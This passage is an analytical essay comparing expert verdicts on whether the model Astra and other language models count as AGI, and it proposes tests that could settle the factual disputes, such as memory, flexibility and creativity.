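Some published verdicts on AGI would stay the same even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. They based this on breadth, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of abilities.

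Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from the same year, a score of only 27%. The two verdicts are compatible because one concerns the range of tasks a system can attempt, while the other requires human-level performance on each function.

The argument about language includes Agüera y Arcas's factual claim that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. People, by contrast, can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or do mathematics. The 2023 factor analysis of 29 models gives some reason to doubt his claim, since it found separate factors for reasoning and language modeling.

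In *Nature* in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues also argued that AI already had general intelligence. Part of their case was that no individual person is good at everything either. This is a stronger objection to definitions that require expert skill in every field than to the cognitive definition, because an ordinary adult can store new memories and GPT-5 could not.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. Current models don't meet this standard because they learn from vastly more text than a person reads in a lifetime, though people who accept that fact can still disagree about whether it matters. Humans would also fail Bach's standard by definition, since it requires learning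 better than humans do.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI, because the term has no definition stable enough to judge it by. But without a usable definition, nobody can say whether Astra is an AGI. The question can be answered once a tester has stated a definition.

Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would end if a system had crossed the threshold. That holds only if people share a threshold, but its commentary lists four: economic value for OpenAI, learning efficiency for Chollet, a cognitive profile for DeepMind, and faster scientific research for Anthropic. A system could meet one and fail another, so the dispute would continue.

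Memory raises a similar issue. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, Brockman said that it makes no fundamental difference whether memory is in the model's parameters or in a scratchpad, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat the scratchpad as a workaround. More testing could show how well the scratchpad works, but the two sides would still have to agree on whether it counts.

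### Disagreements about what Astra can do

Other disagreements concern facts that testers could check. Walsh said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched every human cognitive capability, and predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. His prediction uses nearly the same standard as the cognitive definition, and researchers could easily test it by giving Astra and a group of eight-year-olds the same simple tasks. One reliable failure at a basic task would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not the claim that it matches them at most things.

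In a passage that gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus says multiple reports suggest that Astra is "a genuine advance", and he welcomes its use of symbolic models of the world, an approach he has long recommended. His main factual objection, made with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, don't establish flexibility in the real world.

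OpenAI, by contrast, says Astra handles the most demanding professional work with unmatched accuracy and judgment. Testers could compare these claims by giving Astra and qualified people the same unpublished jobs, including some that change partway through. If Astra did as well as the people, the objection about flexibility would be much weaker. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distinguish statistical approximation from general intelligence, and someone who cares about the underlying process might not accept success at work as an answer.

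Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. AGI is supposed to match people, so the first remark is an odd reason to withhold the label. If Astra could do everything Goertzel can, it would far exceed the standard of an ordinary adult. The second remark is more useful because it can be tested. Judges could compare original work by Astra and by a group of people without knowing who produced it.

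Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since done better in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Their results strengthen the case that AI can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, but GPT-6 Astra's results were already good evidence of that. The newer results don't show whether either model can remember a story for two days, understand a joke in a film or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
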